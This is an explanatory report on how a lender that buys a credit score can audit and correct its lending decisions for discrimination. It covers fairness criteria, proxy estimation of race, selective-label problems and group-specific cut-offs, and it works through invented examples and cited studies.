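# Auditing and correcting a bought-in credit score for discrimination when the lender cannot see the model

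## What a lender sees when it buys a credit score

A credit score is a number that ranks people by how likely they are to repay a loan. Many banks and other lenders don't compute it themselves but buy it from a credit bureau, a company that collects records of people's borrowing, or from another vendor. They use it to decide who gets a loan and at what price. The seller (from here on, the scorer) keeps the model and the data behind it, and gives the lender the score.

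This arrangement causes trouble when approvals differ between protected groups, meaning people who share a trait, such as race, sex or age, on which the law forbids discrimination. The lender may notice that one group gets fewer loans, but it can neither inspect the model to find out why nor retrain it. It can only change the scores it receives or the decisions it bases on them, which researchers call post-processing. How much a lender can do this way depends on what it knows, which is easiest to see by following one application.

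### The scorer's side

When someone applies for a car loan and the bank asks a credit bureau for a score, the bureau computes it on request from the applicant's credit record. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) lists four sources for such a record: lenders' reports on each account (balance, limit, late payments), court records such as bankruptcies, collection agencies, and a log of who has asked to see the file. At that time, each of the three national US bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, held records on perhaps 1.5 billion accounts.

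The model that turns a credit record into a number is built beforehand. The Federal Reserve built one for its study, imitating industry practice, and documented the steps. The example is old, but commercial scorers do not publish theirs in this detail. The staff took 301,536 credit records as they stood in June 2003 and looked at them again in December 2004. A person counted as "bad" if any account in those 18 months fell 90 days behind or ended in bankruptcy, repossession, collection or a charge-off (the lender writing off the debt). A person who paid on time, with at most one payment 30 days late, counted as "good". The staff excluded everyone in between from the estimation.

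Next came the features. TransUnion supplied 312 summary measures, such as the number of months since the oldest account was new. The Federal Reserve's procedure cut each measure into ranges, placing the cuts where they best predicted payment, and then picked the most useful measures. It did this separately for thin files, files with a serious blemish and clean files. Nineteen measures made it into the finished model. Scorers typically find the weights by logistic regression:

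$$\ln\frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})} = w_0 + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_kx_k$$

Here $x_j$ is 1 if the applicant falls in range $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the weight on that range. The scorer then rescales the result to a familiar scale, which keeps applicants in the same order.

The bank had no part in any of these choices, and each can affect groups differently even though race appears nowhere in the process. *Introduction to Credit Scoring*, published by FICO, the company behind the most widely used US score, lists race, sex, age and income among the factors its scores do not use. It answers "No" to the question of whether the scores are unfair to minorities, citing unnamed independent research.

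A credit score can still be correlated with a trait that the model leaves out. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, that many features that each correlate only slightly with group membership can together predict it accurately. Credit records also differ by group. In its sample, the Federal Reserve found that Black people were less likely than others to have a mortgage or a revolving account, and much more likely to have a collection item or a public record. Hiller and Jones (2022), in *Who's Keeping Score?*, describe newer scoring products that go beyond credit records and use data such as college admission test scores or the hour at which a person applies. They warn that such data can correlate highly with race and national origin.

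### What arrives at the bank

The lender gets a number, usually between 300 and 850, and a short ordered list of reasons. FICO (2013) published the full set of reasons for its scores. Typical entries are "Amount owed on accounts is too high" and "Too many inquiries last 12 months". The lender does not learn what amount counts as too high, or how many points the problem took off the score. A newer list, from FICO (2025), has entries of the same kind, but customers' contracts limit it to internal use.

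FICO also gives approximate weights for five categories: payment history 35%, amounts owed 30%, length of history 15%, new credit 10% and mix of credit 10%. It adds that the importance of any one factor depends on the rest of the file, so nobody can recompute a score from these percentages. Scorers publish default rates by score as well. According to Fair Isaac figures that the Federal Reserve reprinted, about 40% of new accounts went bad among people scoring below 520, against less than 1% at 760 or above. Those are averages over a broad population, so the bank has to work out the default rate for its own car loans at a score of 680, for example, from its own loans.

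A lender sometimes receives no score for an applicant. A FICO score requires at least one account that is at least six months old and one that a lender has reported on in the past six months. About 20% of the people in the Federal Reserve's sample had neither of the two commercial scores it examined, and Black people, younger people and residents of poorer areas were less likely to have one. A lender that rejects everyone without a score can therefore create a disparity before it applies any cut-off.

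| | Scorer | Lender |
|---|---|---|
| Training sample, definition of default, features, weights | Knows them | Sees at most a general description |
| Applicant's credit record | Holds it | Can buy a copy of the report |
| Score and reasons | Produces them | Receives them |
| Income and other application details | Usually lacks them | Holds them |
| Cut-off and other approval rules | Does not set them | Sets them |
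| Repayment of the lender's own loans | Knows what the lender reports | Knows it, for approved applicants only |

### Two ways to use the number

The simpler way to use the score is to set a cut-off. The bank might approve everyone who scores 660 or above and refuse the rest. There is no industry-wide cut-off, and each lender chooses its own based on how much risk it will accept.

In the other use, the lender combines the score with other information. The Federal Reserve describes grids in which each cell combines a range of scores with a range of loan-to-value ratios (the size of the loan against the value of what it pays for), so that a bigger down payment can make up for a weaker score. A bank may also include the score in its own scorecard, along with income and existing debts. With either method, it may also set limits, such as a maximum ratio of debt to income, and may reject an applicant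 who fails one, whatever the score.

### Where a correction can enter

*Fairness in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann, 2021) sorts the known remedies by when they act. Pre-processing changes the training data, typically so that the features carry less information about group membership. With in-processing, the model-builder adds a fairness condition to the objective that training optimises. Post-processing leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its scores or the decisions based on them.

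For a bought-in score, the first two happen on the scorer's premises. The sample behind VantageScore, a score that the three bureaus developed together, ran to about 15 million credit files, and a bank that buys the score has neither those files nor the code that fitted the model to them. In-processing, as Kozodoi and colleagues point out, needs full access to both. Post-processing needs neither. According to Caton and Haas (2020), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, it requires only the model's predictions and each person's group, which is why they recommend it for black-box models. (Lenders often lack the group as well, a problem for the next section.)

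Kozodoi and colleagues note that post-processing is often less effective than the alternatives and can greatly reduce accuracy. In their tests on seven credit data sets, the methods that balanced profit and fairness well were in-processing ones, which this lender cannot use. A bank with its own scorecard is slightly better placed because it can apply any of the three remedies to that scorecard, although the bought-in score still enters it as a finished column of numbers.

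### Measuring fairness in lending terms

Let $Y=1$ if an applicant would repay and $Y=0$ if the applicant would default, as the lender defines default. Let $D=1$ if the lender approves the applicant and $D=0$ if it refuses. Let $S$ be the score and $A$ the applicant's group, where $a$ and $b$ are any two groups. With a simple cut-off $c$, the lender approves when $S \ge c$. Throughout, "positive" means approved, and a higher score indicates lower risk. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan warn that work on default prediction often treats default as the "positive" outcome, which swaps the meanings of false positives and false negatives.

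Two rates do most of the work. The true positive rate is the share approved among applicants who would repay, and the false positive rate is the share approved among applicants who would default:

$$TPR_a = P(D=1 \mid Y=1, A=a) \qquad FPR_a = P(D=1 \mid Y=0, A=a)$$

**Independence** requires equal approval rates. If the bank approves 60% of one group, it approves 60% of the other:

$$P(D=1 \mid A=a) = P(D=1 \mid A=b)$$

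A careless lender can pass this test. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan imagine an employer that hires the same share of applicants from two groups but selects carefully in one and carelessly in the other. A lender that did the same would see more defaults in the second group, and that group's record would then look worse than if the lender had selected carefully.

**Separation** requires both error rates to match, so that good payers have the same chance of a loan in every group, and so do future defaulters:

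$$TPR_a = TPR_b \quad \text{and} \quad FPR_a = FPR_b$$

**Equal opportunity** requires only the first condition, $TPR_a = TPR_b$. People who would repay must be approved at the same rate in both groups, but approval rates for people who would default can differ.

Kozodoi and colleagues favour separation for lending because both kinds of mistake hurt applicants. Someone who would have repaid loses an opportunity if the bank refuses them, while a borrower who cannot repay ends up in debt and finds later credit harder to get. The usual objection is that when repayment rates differ between groups, even the most accurate model will generally have unequal error rates, so equalising them makes some predictions less accurate than they could be. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan reply that comparing error rates still shows who is harmed by the mistakes. That is a good reason to measure separation, but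 it does not prove that a lender should enforce it.

**Calibration within groups** concerns the score itself. The same score must mean the same chance of repayment whoever holds it:

$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s, A=a) = P(Y=1 \mid S=s, A=b) \quad \text{for every score } s$$

Where the score is a probability, the usual definition also requires both sides to equal $s$. Some credit papers, including one by Kozodoi and colleagues, use "sufficiency" for a looser test, which is whether approved applicants repay at the same rate in each group. A score can pass one test and fail the other. In an invented example, each group has 1,000 applicants and the only possible scores are 620, 680 and 740. In both groups, 60% of people repay at 620, 80% at 680 and 90% at 740, so the score is calibrated. The bank sets its cut-off at 680.

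| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants at 620, 680, 740 | 200, 300, 500 | 500, 300, 200 |
| Approval rate | 80% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 690 of 810 = 85% | 420 of 720 = 58% |
| False positive rate | 110 of 190 = 58% | 80 of 280 = 29% |
| Repayment among the approved | 690 of 800 = 86% | 420 of 500 = 84% |

The decisions fail independence, separation and equal opportunity. Even the repayment rates of approved applicants differ, because more of group a's approvals sit at 740. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, set out the general rule: if a score satisfies independence or separation, a single cut-off preserves the property, but a calibrated score generally loses its equal meaning once a cut-off reduces it to yes or no. (Why a lender cannot usually have all the criteria at once is a matter for the section on recalibration.)

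If the lender raises the cut-off to 740, approved applicants repay at 90% in both groups, which looks like an improvement. But approval rates fall to 50% for group a and 20% for group b, so group b's rate drops from 63% of group a's to 40%, even though the score itself hasn't changed. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) treats this dependence on the cut-off as a weakness of such measures, since they assess the combined effect of the model and the decision rule. That is a weakness when comparing models, but the combined effect is the right thing for a lender to measure because it has to account for its decisions.

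### A fair score inside an unfair decision

The guarantee for independence and separation holds only while the bank lends on the score alone. Suppose the bank adds a cap on debt relative to income, and consider 100 applicants in each group who would all repay. Tested separately, the score cut-off and the debt cap each pass 80 applicants per group, so each rule satisfies equal opportunity. In group a, the same 20 people fail both rules, so 80 get loans. In group b, the 20 who fail one rule all pass the other, so only 60 get loans.

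Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Pipelines*, give the arithmetic behind this. When applicants must clear two stages, the final true positive rate is a product:

$$TPR_a = P(\text{pass 1} \mid Y=1, A=a) \times P(\text{pass 2} \mid \text{pass 1}, Y=1, A=a)$$

The product is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for group a and 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 for group b. The second factor covers only people who passed the first stage, so a separate test of the debt cap on all applicants does not measure it.

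Their formula also poses a problem for anyone buying a score, because both factors use the same $Y$, the final outcome. Bower and colleagues concede that this assumption often fails when different organisations run the stages, and it does fail for a bought-in score. A generic score predicts serious delinquency on a person's credit accounts in general over the next 18 to 24 months, whereas the bank wants to know whether this applicant will repay this car loan. A scorer could truthfully report equal true positive rates on its own outcome even if the rates differed on the bank's.

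Theoretical work on individual fairness, a stricter standard under which similar people must have similar chances, supports the same conclusion. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, show that just two stages, each fair by itself, can form a system that is unfair to any degree. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, prove that components which look unfair can also combine into a fair system, and conclude that tests of single components cannot safely establish whether the whole system is fair or unfair. For instance, a bank that reviews applicants just below its cut-off by hand might offset a gap between groups that the cut-off creates, or widen it. The bank cannot learn which has happened from a scorer's certificate of fairness; it needs its own final decisions, broken down by group.

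## Measuring unequal outcomes from the lender's own records

An audit of the bank's decisions starts from a table with one row per application and columns for the score $S$, the decision $D$, repayment $Y$ and the applicant's group $A$. Applicants without a score belong in the table too, because the bank also decides on them. It also helps to record approval and funding separately, since some applicants turn down the offer and the bank never learns whether they would have repaid.

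Two of the columns are usually incomplete. The bank doesn't know how the people it refused would have repaid, and for most US loans it doesn't know anyone's race. The measures are easiest to follow on a complete table, so this report explains them on one first and then deals with the missing data.

### The standard measures

For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about how US lenders test for discrimination. The interviewees named three tests: the adverse impact ratio, the standardized mean difference and marginal effects.

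The adverse impact ratio divides one group's approval rate by that of the most favoured group, here $a$:

$$AIR_b = \frac{P(D=1 \mid A=b)}{P(D=1 \mid A=a)}$$

The two groups of hypothetical applicants in the previous section were approved at rates of 80% and 50%, which is a ratio of 0.625. People often compare such ratios with 0.8, the threshold in the "four-fifths rule". The rule comes from guidelines on employee selection that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, and it has no official standing in lending. Black and colleagues found that lenders differ in how large a disparity must be to prompt further analysis. Their interviewees attributed this partly to a lack of clear guidance from regulators.

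The ratio of approval rates can also hide a large difference in refusals when approval rates are high. If a bank approves 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio looks acceptable at 0.92, yet the second group is refused five times as often. A marginal effect is instead the gap in the probability of approval, in percentage points (30 in the earlier invented example), and lenders can estimate it with a regression.

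The standardized mean difference compares the scores themselves, before any cut-off:

$$SMD_b = \frac{\bar S_b - \bar S_a}{s}$$

Here $\bar S_a$ and $\bar S_b$ are the average scores and $s$ is the standard deviation of scores within the groups. In the example the averages are 698 and 662 and $s$ is about 47, so the difference is −0.77. Moving the cut-off doesn't change this figure, but the figure gives little information about applicants near the cut-off, whose outcomes depend on the shape of the two distributions there.

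The auditor also computes each group's true and false positive rates, as in the previous section.

To draw a calibration curve, the auditor sorts borrowers into score bands and computes the share who repaid in each band $k$:

$$\hat r_a(k) = \frac{\text{borrowers of group } a \text{ in band } k \text{ who repaid}}{\text{all borrowers of group } a \text{ in band } k}$$

If the score is calibrated within groups, the groups' curves differ only by chance. If group b's curve lies above group a's, group b's borrowers repay more often than group a's borrowers with the same score, and a lender with a single cut-off is refusing people in group b who are safer than some of those it accepts in group a. Narrow score bands contain fewer borrowers, which makes the curves noisy. With 50 borrowers in a band and a repayment rate of 90%, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points.

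One lawyer described a related check to Black and colleagues. The bank compares each group's predicted default rate with its historical rate, and if the model doesn't widen the historical gap between groups, the bank rates it as low risk. The invented score would pass, even though it produces an adverse impact ratio of 0.625. The check can show that a score doesn't exaggerate past differences in default, but it can't replace checking who gets the loans.

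Any of these gaps could be luck. For approval rates $p_a$ and $p_b$ among $n_a$ and $n_b$ applicants, with $p$ the approval rate of everyone together, the usual test statistic is

$$z = \frac{p_a - p_b}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_a}+\frac{1}{n_b}\right)}}$$

By convention, a $z$ value beyond ±1.96 counts as statistically significant. With 1,000 applicants per group, approval rates of 80% and 50% give $z = 14$. With ten per group, the same rates give $z = 1.4$, so the difference could easily be due to chance. In very large samples, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. With 100,000 applicants per group, approval rates of 80.0% and 79.5% give $z = 2.8$, although the adverse impact ratio is 0.99. Lenders therefore look at practical as well as statistical significance.

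### Measuring the whole score

A lender that is thinking of moving its cut-off will want error rates at every possible cut-off. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, use a curve for each group, the ROC curve, which traces the false and true positive rates as the cut-off $t$ moves:

$$C_a(t) = \big(P(S \ge t \mid Y=0, A=a),\; P(S \ge t \mid Y=1, A=a)\big)$$

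A score satisfies separation at every cut-off only if $C_a(t) = C_b(t)$ for all $t$. It isn't enough for the two curves to look the same on paper. If group b reaches each point on the curve at a cut-off 40 points lower, the score sorts good payers from bad equally well in both groups, but a shared cut-off still gives them different error rates. If one curve lies below the other, the score is less informative about that group. Hardt and colleagues found this for minority groups in credit scores from 2003. (The section on what changing the output cannot repair deals with the consequences.)

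*A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* offers another measure that needs no cut-off. It measures the distance between each person's predicted probability and actual outcome, and compares how these errors are distributed in each group. To test the difference, the method shuffles the group labels many times and counts how often the shuffled data produce a gap as large as the real one. In simulations, very unequal group sizes could make the fairer mechanism look worse when the measure was compared directly, but the shuffling test still gave the right answer. On US mortgage data, the test found unequal errors in all four types of model tried. A lender with a bought-in score would first have to use its own loans to convert the score into a repayment probability.

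### When the group is missing

US law generally bars lenders from collecting race and ethnicity on applications for car loans, credit cards and student loans. Mortgages are the main exception. Lenders therefore estimate race and ethnicity, usually with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Many of the people Black and colleagues interviewed said BISG became the industry standard after the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, published a paper on it. The CFPB also used it in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans.

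BISG combines two facts from the census by Bayes' rule. For an applicant with surname $n$ who lives in area $g$, the probability of belonging to group $b$ is

$$P(b \mid n, g) = \frac{P(b \mid n)\,P(g \mid b)}{\sum_{r} P(r \mid n)\,P(g \mid r)}$$

where $P(b \mid n)$ is the share of people with that surname who belong to group b, $P(g \mid b)$ is the share of all group b members who live in that area, and the sum runs over all groups. The formula assumes that, within a group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live.

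Suppose there are two groups, and 40% of people with the applicant's surname belong to group b. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to 3 in every 10,000 members of group b and 1 in every 10,000 members of group a. The probability is then

$$\frac{0.4 \times 3}{0.4 \times 3 + 0.6 \times 1} = \frac{1.2}{1.8} \approx 67\%$$

The lender can now count this person as a member of group b, or as two thirds of one. Both choices can go wrong. To see how, take a bank that has only the address to go on and serves two neighbourhoods:

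| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Of whom group a, group b | 900, 100 | 100, 900 |
| Approved | 800 | 500 |

The bank knows these totals but not which individuals belong to which group. Suppose that, within each neighbourhood, both groups have the same chance of approval. The true approval rates are then 77% for group a and 53% for group b, a gap of 24 points. A bank that assigns everyone to their neighbourhood's majority group gets 80% and 50%, a gap of 30 points. This overstates the disparity because everyone the bank counts as group b lives in the south, where approval rates are low for both groups. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) cites two earlier studies of mortgage data in which guessed race also tended to overstate the disparity, and a third in which the result depended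 heavily on how probable a guess had to be before the analyst used it.

Counting people fractionally gives the correct 24 points here. But suppose that group b does worse than its neighbours, with 50 of its 100 applicants approved in the north and 420 of 900 in the south. The totals in the table and the fractional estimate of 24 stay the same, but the true gap is 36 points. The fractional method is right only if decisions are unrelated to group once surname and address are known. Kallus and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic, since these two crude facts are unlikely to capture everything that links race to loan approval. It is also an odd assumption for an audit, because it rules out in advance that a bank treats neighbours of different races differently.

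More data of the same kind won't help. Kallus and colleagues prove that unless the proxies predict either group or outcome perfectly, different true disparities fit the same records. What the lender can still compute is a range. In each area $g$, the share of applicants who are both in group b and approved must satisfy

$$\max\{0,\; P(D=1 \mid g) + P(b \mid g) - 1\} \;\le\; P(D=1, b \mid g) \;\le\; \min\{P(D=1 \mid g),\; P(b \mid g)\}$$

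In the south, the bank refused only 500 people, so at least 400 of the 900 group b applicants must have got a loan. At most 500 did, because the bank approved only 500 loans there. In the north, between 0 and 100 group b applicants got a loan. Group b's overall approval rate is therefore between 40% and 60%. Group a received the remaining approvals, so its rate falls from 90% to 70% as group b's rises. The gap is between 10 and 50 points, which is a wide range but proves that a gap exists.

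The proof depends on how segregated the neighbourhoods are. If they were split 70–30 instead of 90–10, the same approvals would be consistent with anything from a 70-point gap in favour of group a to a 30-point gap in favour of group b.

Kallus and colleagues tried their bounds on 14,903 US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, where applicants had reported their race, so the true disparity was known. The data had no surnames, so they used county, income or both as proxies. The ranges always contained the true disparity, but they were wide and all included zero. BISG with a surname and a small census area should do better than a county, although we can't tell from this test how much better. The extremes of a range are also possible only if the lender behaves rather strangely, such as by refusing every group b applicant in the north. A sensible lender would report the BISG estimate together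 with the range, and treat the estimate as a reason to investigate further.

### When repayment is missing

A bank learns whether an applicant will repay only if it lends to them. Researchers call the missing data on rejected applicants the selective labels problem. The bank therefore cannot use its borrowers' records to compute the true positive rate of its own decisions. It approved every borrower, so the calculation would give 100% for every group.

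The bank can compute how a stricter cut-off would have treated its borrowers, but this is misleading too. In the example from the previous section, the bank lends at 680 and above. Suppose it considers raising the cut-off to 740. Among the borrowers who repaid, 65% of group a and 43% of group b score that high, a gap of 22 points. Among all applicants who would repay, the figures are 56% and 25%, a gap of 31 points. The borrower data leave out the applicants at 620 who would repay, 120 in group a and 300 in group b.

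Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, found the same pattern in a test based on 7,414 personal loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which had funded 44.9% of them. They simulated funding decisions and defaults from models fitted to the real data, so that every applicant had a known outcome. They compared average predicted risk between applicants from disadvantaged regions and the rest. Evaluating only funded applicants understated the disparity for every method they tried.

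The traditional remedy is reject inference, which fills in the missing outcomes. In one version, the lender fits a model on its borrowers that predicts repayment from the application data $x$, and applies it to everyone. With $\hat\mu(x)$ as the predicted probability of repayment, the estimated true positive rate is

$$\widehat{TPR}_a = \frac{\sum_{i \in a} D_i\,\hat\mu(x_i)}{\sum_{i \in a} \hat\mu(x_i)}$$

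so a refused applicant with a 70% chance of repaying counts as 0.7 of a good payer whom the bank turned away.

This works under two assumptions. Among applicants with the same data $x$, those with and without a loan must be equally likely to repay, and at every $x$, some applicants must have received a loan. Lenders rarely satisfy both. If software makes every decision from recorded data, the first assumption is plausible, but a strict cut-off breaks the second. With a cut-off of 680, for example, nobody at 620 got a loan, so the model has to extrapolate from borrowers at 680 and above. If loan officers make exceptions, there will be some borrowers at 620, but the officers probably chose them for reasons that aren't in the file. Applicants who decline an offer are another problem, because people with better offers elsewhere may also be more likely to repay. The simulation by Coston and colleagues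 doesn't show how much violating the first assumption matters, since its outcomes satisfied that assumption by construction.

A lender can get real outcomes for applicants below its cut-off by approving a small random share of them, but some of those loans will go bad.

Even complete repayment data can mislead if the bank's own terms affect repayment. The same person is more likely to default at 18% interest than at 9%. If group b gets the more expensive loans, its recorded defaults partly reflect the bank's pricing. Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2021), in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, propose calculating error rates from the outcomes that would occur if everyone received the same decision. Their example is a school that assigns tutors to pupils at risk of failing. They simulated a predictor with equal observed error rates in two groups. It identified the pupils who needed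 help equally well in both groups only if tutoring had no effect, and the gap grew as tutoring became more effective. For loans, the equivalent is to define $Y$ as repayment on the same standard terms, which again requires modelling outcomes the bank never observed.

### Residual unfairness

Selective labels also undermine corrections. Suppose a bank uses data on past borrowers to set a separate cut-off for each group, so that true positive rates are equal (the next section explains how). Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, show that the rates can be equal among those borrowers and still unequal among applicants.

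Suppose the people who would repay have scores spread evenly from 600 to 800 in both groups. In the past, the bank lent to everyone in group a but only to those above 700 in group b. To treat the groups equally, it now wants to approve half of the good payers in each. Its records for group a run from 600 to 800, so it sets the cut-off at 700. Its records for group b run from 700 to 800, so it sets the cut-off at 750. On the bank's records, the true positive rate is 50% for both groups. Among actual applicants, it is 50% for group a and 25% for group b. The bank has set a higher cut-off for the group it used to treat more harshly, when a single cut-off of 700 would have approved half of the good payers in both groups.

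The general formula is short. Let $\Delta_a$ be the true positive rate among all applicants in group a minus the rate among those on record. If the correction has equalised the recorded rates, these cancel and the remaining gap is

$$TPR_a - TPR_b = \Delta_a - \Delta_b$$

In the example, $\Delta_a$ is 0 and $\Delta_b$ is −25 points, so the gap is 25 points. Kallus and Zhou call the cause "disparate benefit of the doubt", meaning that among creditworthy applicants, the old policy approved weaker ones in one group than in the other.

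Which group a correction harms depends on how the lender screened earlier applicants, and it may not be the group one would expect. In data on credit card holders, Kallus and Zhou removed the tenth with the lowest incomes and found that a correction fitted on the rest would, over a range of cut-offs, disadvantage people below the median age of about 32. When they instead removed the tenth with the lowest income per dependent, the correction disadvantaged the older half. A lender therefore needs to know what its earlier screening was based on. If the old policy had funded a random share of each group, even a different share for each, no residual gap would arise.

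Their remedy is to weight each past borrower by one over the probability that someone with the same data and group got a loan. If the lender funded one in five applicants of a given kind, each borrower of that kind counts as five applicants. A lender that has kept its refused applications can estimate these probabilities. But the method needs the same two assumptions as reject inference, and it cannot represent kinds of applicants the lender never funded.

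### Why the records do not reveal the cause

Even a table with no missing data, however large, won't show why a disparity exists. Hardt and colleagues prove this with two different hypothetical scenarios that produce identical records.

In both worlds, half of the people belong to group $A=1$ and half to $A=-1$, and $Y$ is 1 if a person repays and −1 if they default.

In the first world, group membership predicts repayment, and the odds of repaying are $e^{2A}$. The scorer has two features. One merely reveals the group, as the language spoken at home might. The other, $X_2$, reflects the person's financial conduct and equals $Y$ plus random noise from a standard normal distribution. The most accurate score adds them up:

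$$S = A + X_2$$

This score gives people points for belonging to the right group.

In the second world, the scorer uses a single feature, such as wealth, as $S$. Wealth is unevenly distributed between the groups, but the odds of repaying depend only on wealth and equal $e^{2S}$.

The two worlds seem to call for different verdicts. Yet in the first world, too, the odds of repaying at a given score are

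$$e^{2A} \times e^{2(S-A)} = e^{2S}$$

The first factor is the group's base odds and the second is the evidence from financial conduct. Group membership cancels out. Someone with a score of 0.5 has a 73% chance of repaying, in either group and in either world. Hardt and colleagues choose the distribution of wealth to match the distribution of scores in the first world, so every combination of score, group and repayment is equally common in both worlds. Approval rates, error rates and calibration curves are therefore identical, and any test based on them must produce the same result for both scores.

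Even the feature values wouldn't settle the matter without knowledge of what the features mean. Hardt and colleagues accordingly present their criterion as a way of "measuring unfairness, rather than proving fairness". A lender that finds a gap can't tell from its table whether the scorer is using a stand-in for race or whether the groups differ in wealth. (Some tests get further by sending queries to the model, and the section on what a lender can obtain from the scorer covers those.)

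### What the Federal Reserve could see

The Federal Reserve had far more information for its 2007 study. Its staff linked 301,536 credit records to demographic data from the Social Security Administration, which no one had done before for a large national sample. They had two commercial scores for the same people, TransUnion's TransRisk score and VantageScore, and a model they had built themselves. They could therefore audit the outputs as a lender would, then examine how their own model worked.

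The audit of outputs found large differences between groups. Black and Hispanic people had lower scores on average than non-Hispanic white and Asian people, and people under 30 had lower scores than older people. Within every group, people with higher scores defaulted less often. But Black and single borrowers defaulted more often than their scores predicted, while Asian and married borrowers, and especially recent immigrants, defaulted less often than predicted. These differences persisted after the staff accounted for other demographic traits and estimated income, although they had no data on wealth or employment history.

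Next they looked for the sources of the gap. On their own score, which ran from 0 to 100, the averages for Black and non-Hispanic white people differed by 28.3 points. More than half of that difference arose because the model used separate formulas for thin files and for files with a serious blemish, and Black people were more likely to have such files. Differences within those categories made up the other 11.0 points, including 7.7 from payment history.

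To find out whether any feature was standing in for race, the staff re-estimated the model on people of a single race. A feature that predicts default only because it indicates race can't help predict default in such a sample, so it should lose its weight. The scores hardly changed, and the Federal Reserve concluded that none of the model's features served as a proxy for race or ethnicity to any substantive degree. This is evidence against the first of the two invented worlds. It doesn't explain why payment histories differ between the groups, and it concerns only the staff's own model, since they couldn't re-estimate the commercial ones.

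When the staff repeated the exercise within a single age group, however, scores fell for younger people and recent immigrants and rose for older people. They traced this to the length of a person's credit history, which was partly a proxy for age and had, surprisingly, been helping the young. A cruder test, dropping the average age of accounts from the formula for clean files, suggested the opposite, because scores rose by 5.4 points for people under 30 and by 6.7 for recent immigrants. But that feature also predicts default in its own right, and removing it discards that information along with the proxy effect. The Federal Reserve thought it better to keep the feature and use the weights from the age-neutral model, which lost less accuracy.

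A lender that buys its score can't change the weights.

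## Setting a separate cut-off for each group

The lender can, however, change its cut-off, and can set a different one for each group. Hardt and colleagues showed in 2016 how to choose these cut-offs so that decisions satisfy equal opportunity or separation at the lowest cost to the lender. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes this kind of post-processing as a standard tool for equalising error rates. US law generally bars lenders from using a different cut-off for each race or sex (the section on corrections that do not use the applicant's group covers this), but the method can be used to show how equal error rates affect applicants and profit.

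### What the lender needs to know

To set the cut-offs, the lender needs each group's ROC curve, which gives the true and false positive rates at every possible cut-off. It also needs to know how many people in each group would repay, and how much it gains or loses on a loan. The lender can set the cut-offs using only totals for each group, but it must know an applicant's group to apply them.

In a new invented example, a bank has 1,000 applicants in each of two groups. In group a, 800 would repay, and in group b, 600 would. The bank currently approves everyone who scores 660 or above.

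| Cut-off | Group a: true positive rate, false positive rate | Group b: true positive rate, false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 740 | 50%, 10% | 20%, 5% |
| 720 | 60%, 15% | 30%, 8% |
| 660 | 80%, 30% | 60%, 20% |
| 620 | 85%, 40% | 80%, 40% |
| 580 | 90%, 50% | 90%, 60% |

Hardt and colleagues assume that the lender knows these rates exactly. In practice, the two bottom rows are hard to fill in because the lender has no repayment records for people it refused. If its guesses for those rows are wrong, its decisions will have the residual unfairness described in the previous section.

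### Equal opportunity takes two cut-offs

At a cut-off of 660, the bank approves 700 people in group a, of whom 640 repay and 60 default. In group b it approves 440, of whom 360 repay and 80 default. The adverse impact ratio is 440/700, or 0.63.

If the bank lowers group b's cut-off to 620, the true positive rate is 80% in both groups, so equal opportunity holds. Approvals in group b rise to 640, and the ratio rises to 0.91. The bank makes 200 more loans, of which 120 are good and 80 are bad.

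Whether that is profitable depends on how much the bank loses on a default compared with what it gains on a repaid loan. *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, a companion page to the 2016 paper by Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt, uses a gain of $300 and a loss of $700. With those amounts, the bank breaks even on a group of loans when 70% of the borrowers repay, but only 60% of the new borrowers do. The bank earns 120 × $300 = $36,000 on the good loans and loses 80 × $700 = $56,000 on the bad ones, so its profit falls from $202,000 to $182,000, about 10%. If a default cost only $450, the same change would not affect the bank's profit.

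Equal opportunity doesn't fix the rate at which the two groups must meet. For any common true positive rate $t$, each group has one cut-off that produces it, and the bank's profit is

$$\text{profit}(t) = \sum_{g} \big[\, G\, n_g\, t \;-\; L\, m_g\, FPR_g(t) \,\big]$$

where $G$ is the gain on a good loan, $L$ is the loss on a default, $n_g$ and $m_g$ are the numbers of people in group $g$ who would repay and default, and $FPR_g(t)$ is the false positive rate that comes with $t$. Hardt and colleagues show that this function has a single peak. A computer can therefore find the best $t$ by trying two values, discarding the stretch beyond the worse one, and repeating. In the example the peak is at 80%, so lowering group b's cut-off to 620 is the cheapest way to satisfy the criterion.

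The bank could also leave group b's cut-off alone and raise group a's to 720, which makes both rates 60%. Equal opportunity holds again and the adverse impact ratio improves to 0.86, but nobody gains a loan, and 160 people in group a who would have repaid are turned away. At a loss of $700 per default, this costs the bank $27,000, more than the $20,000 it costs to lower group b's cut-off. At a loss of $1,000, raising group a's cut-off costs $18,000 and lowering group b's costs $44,000, so a bank that looked only for the cheaper of these two ways to pass the test would raise group a's.

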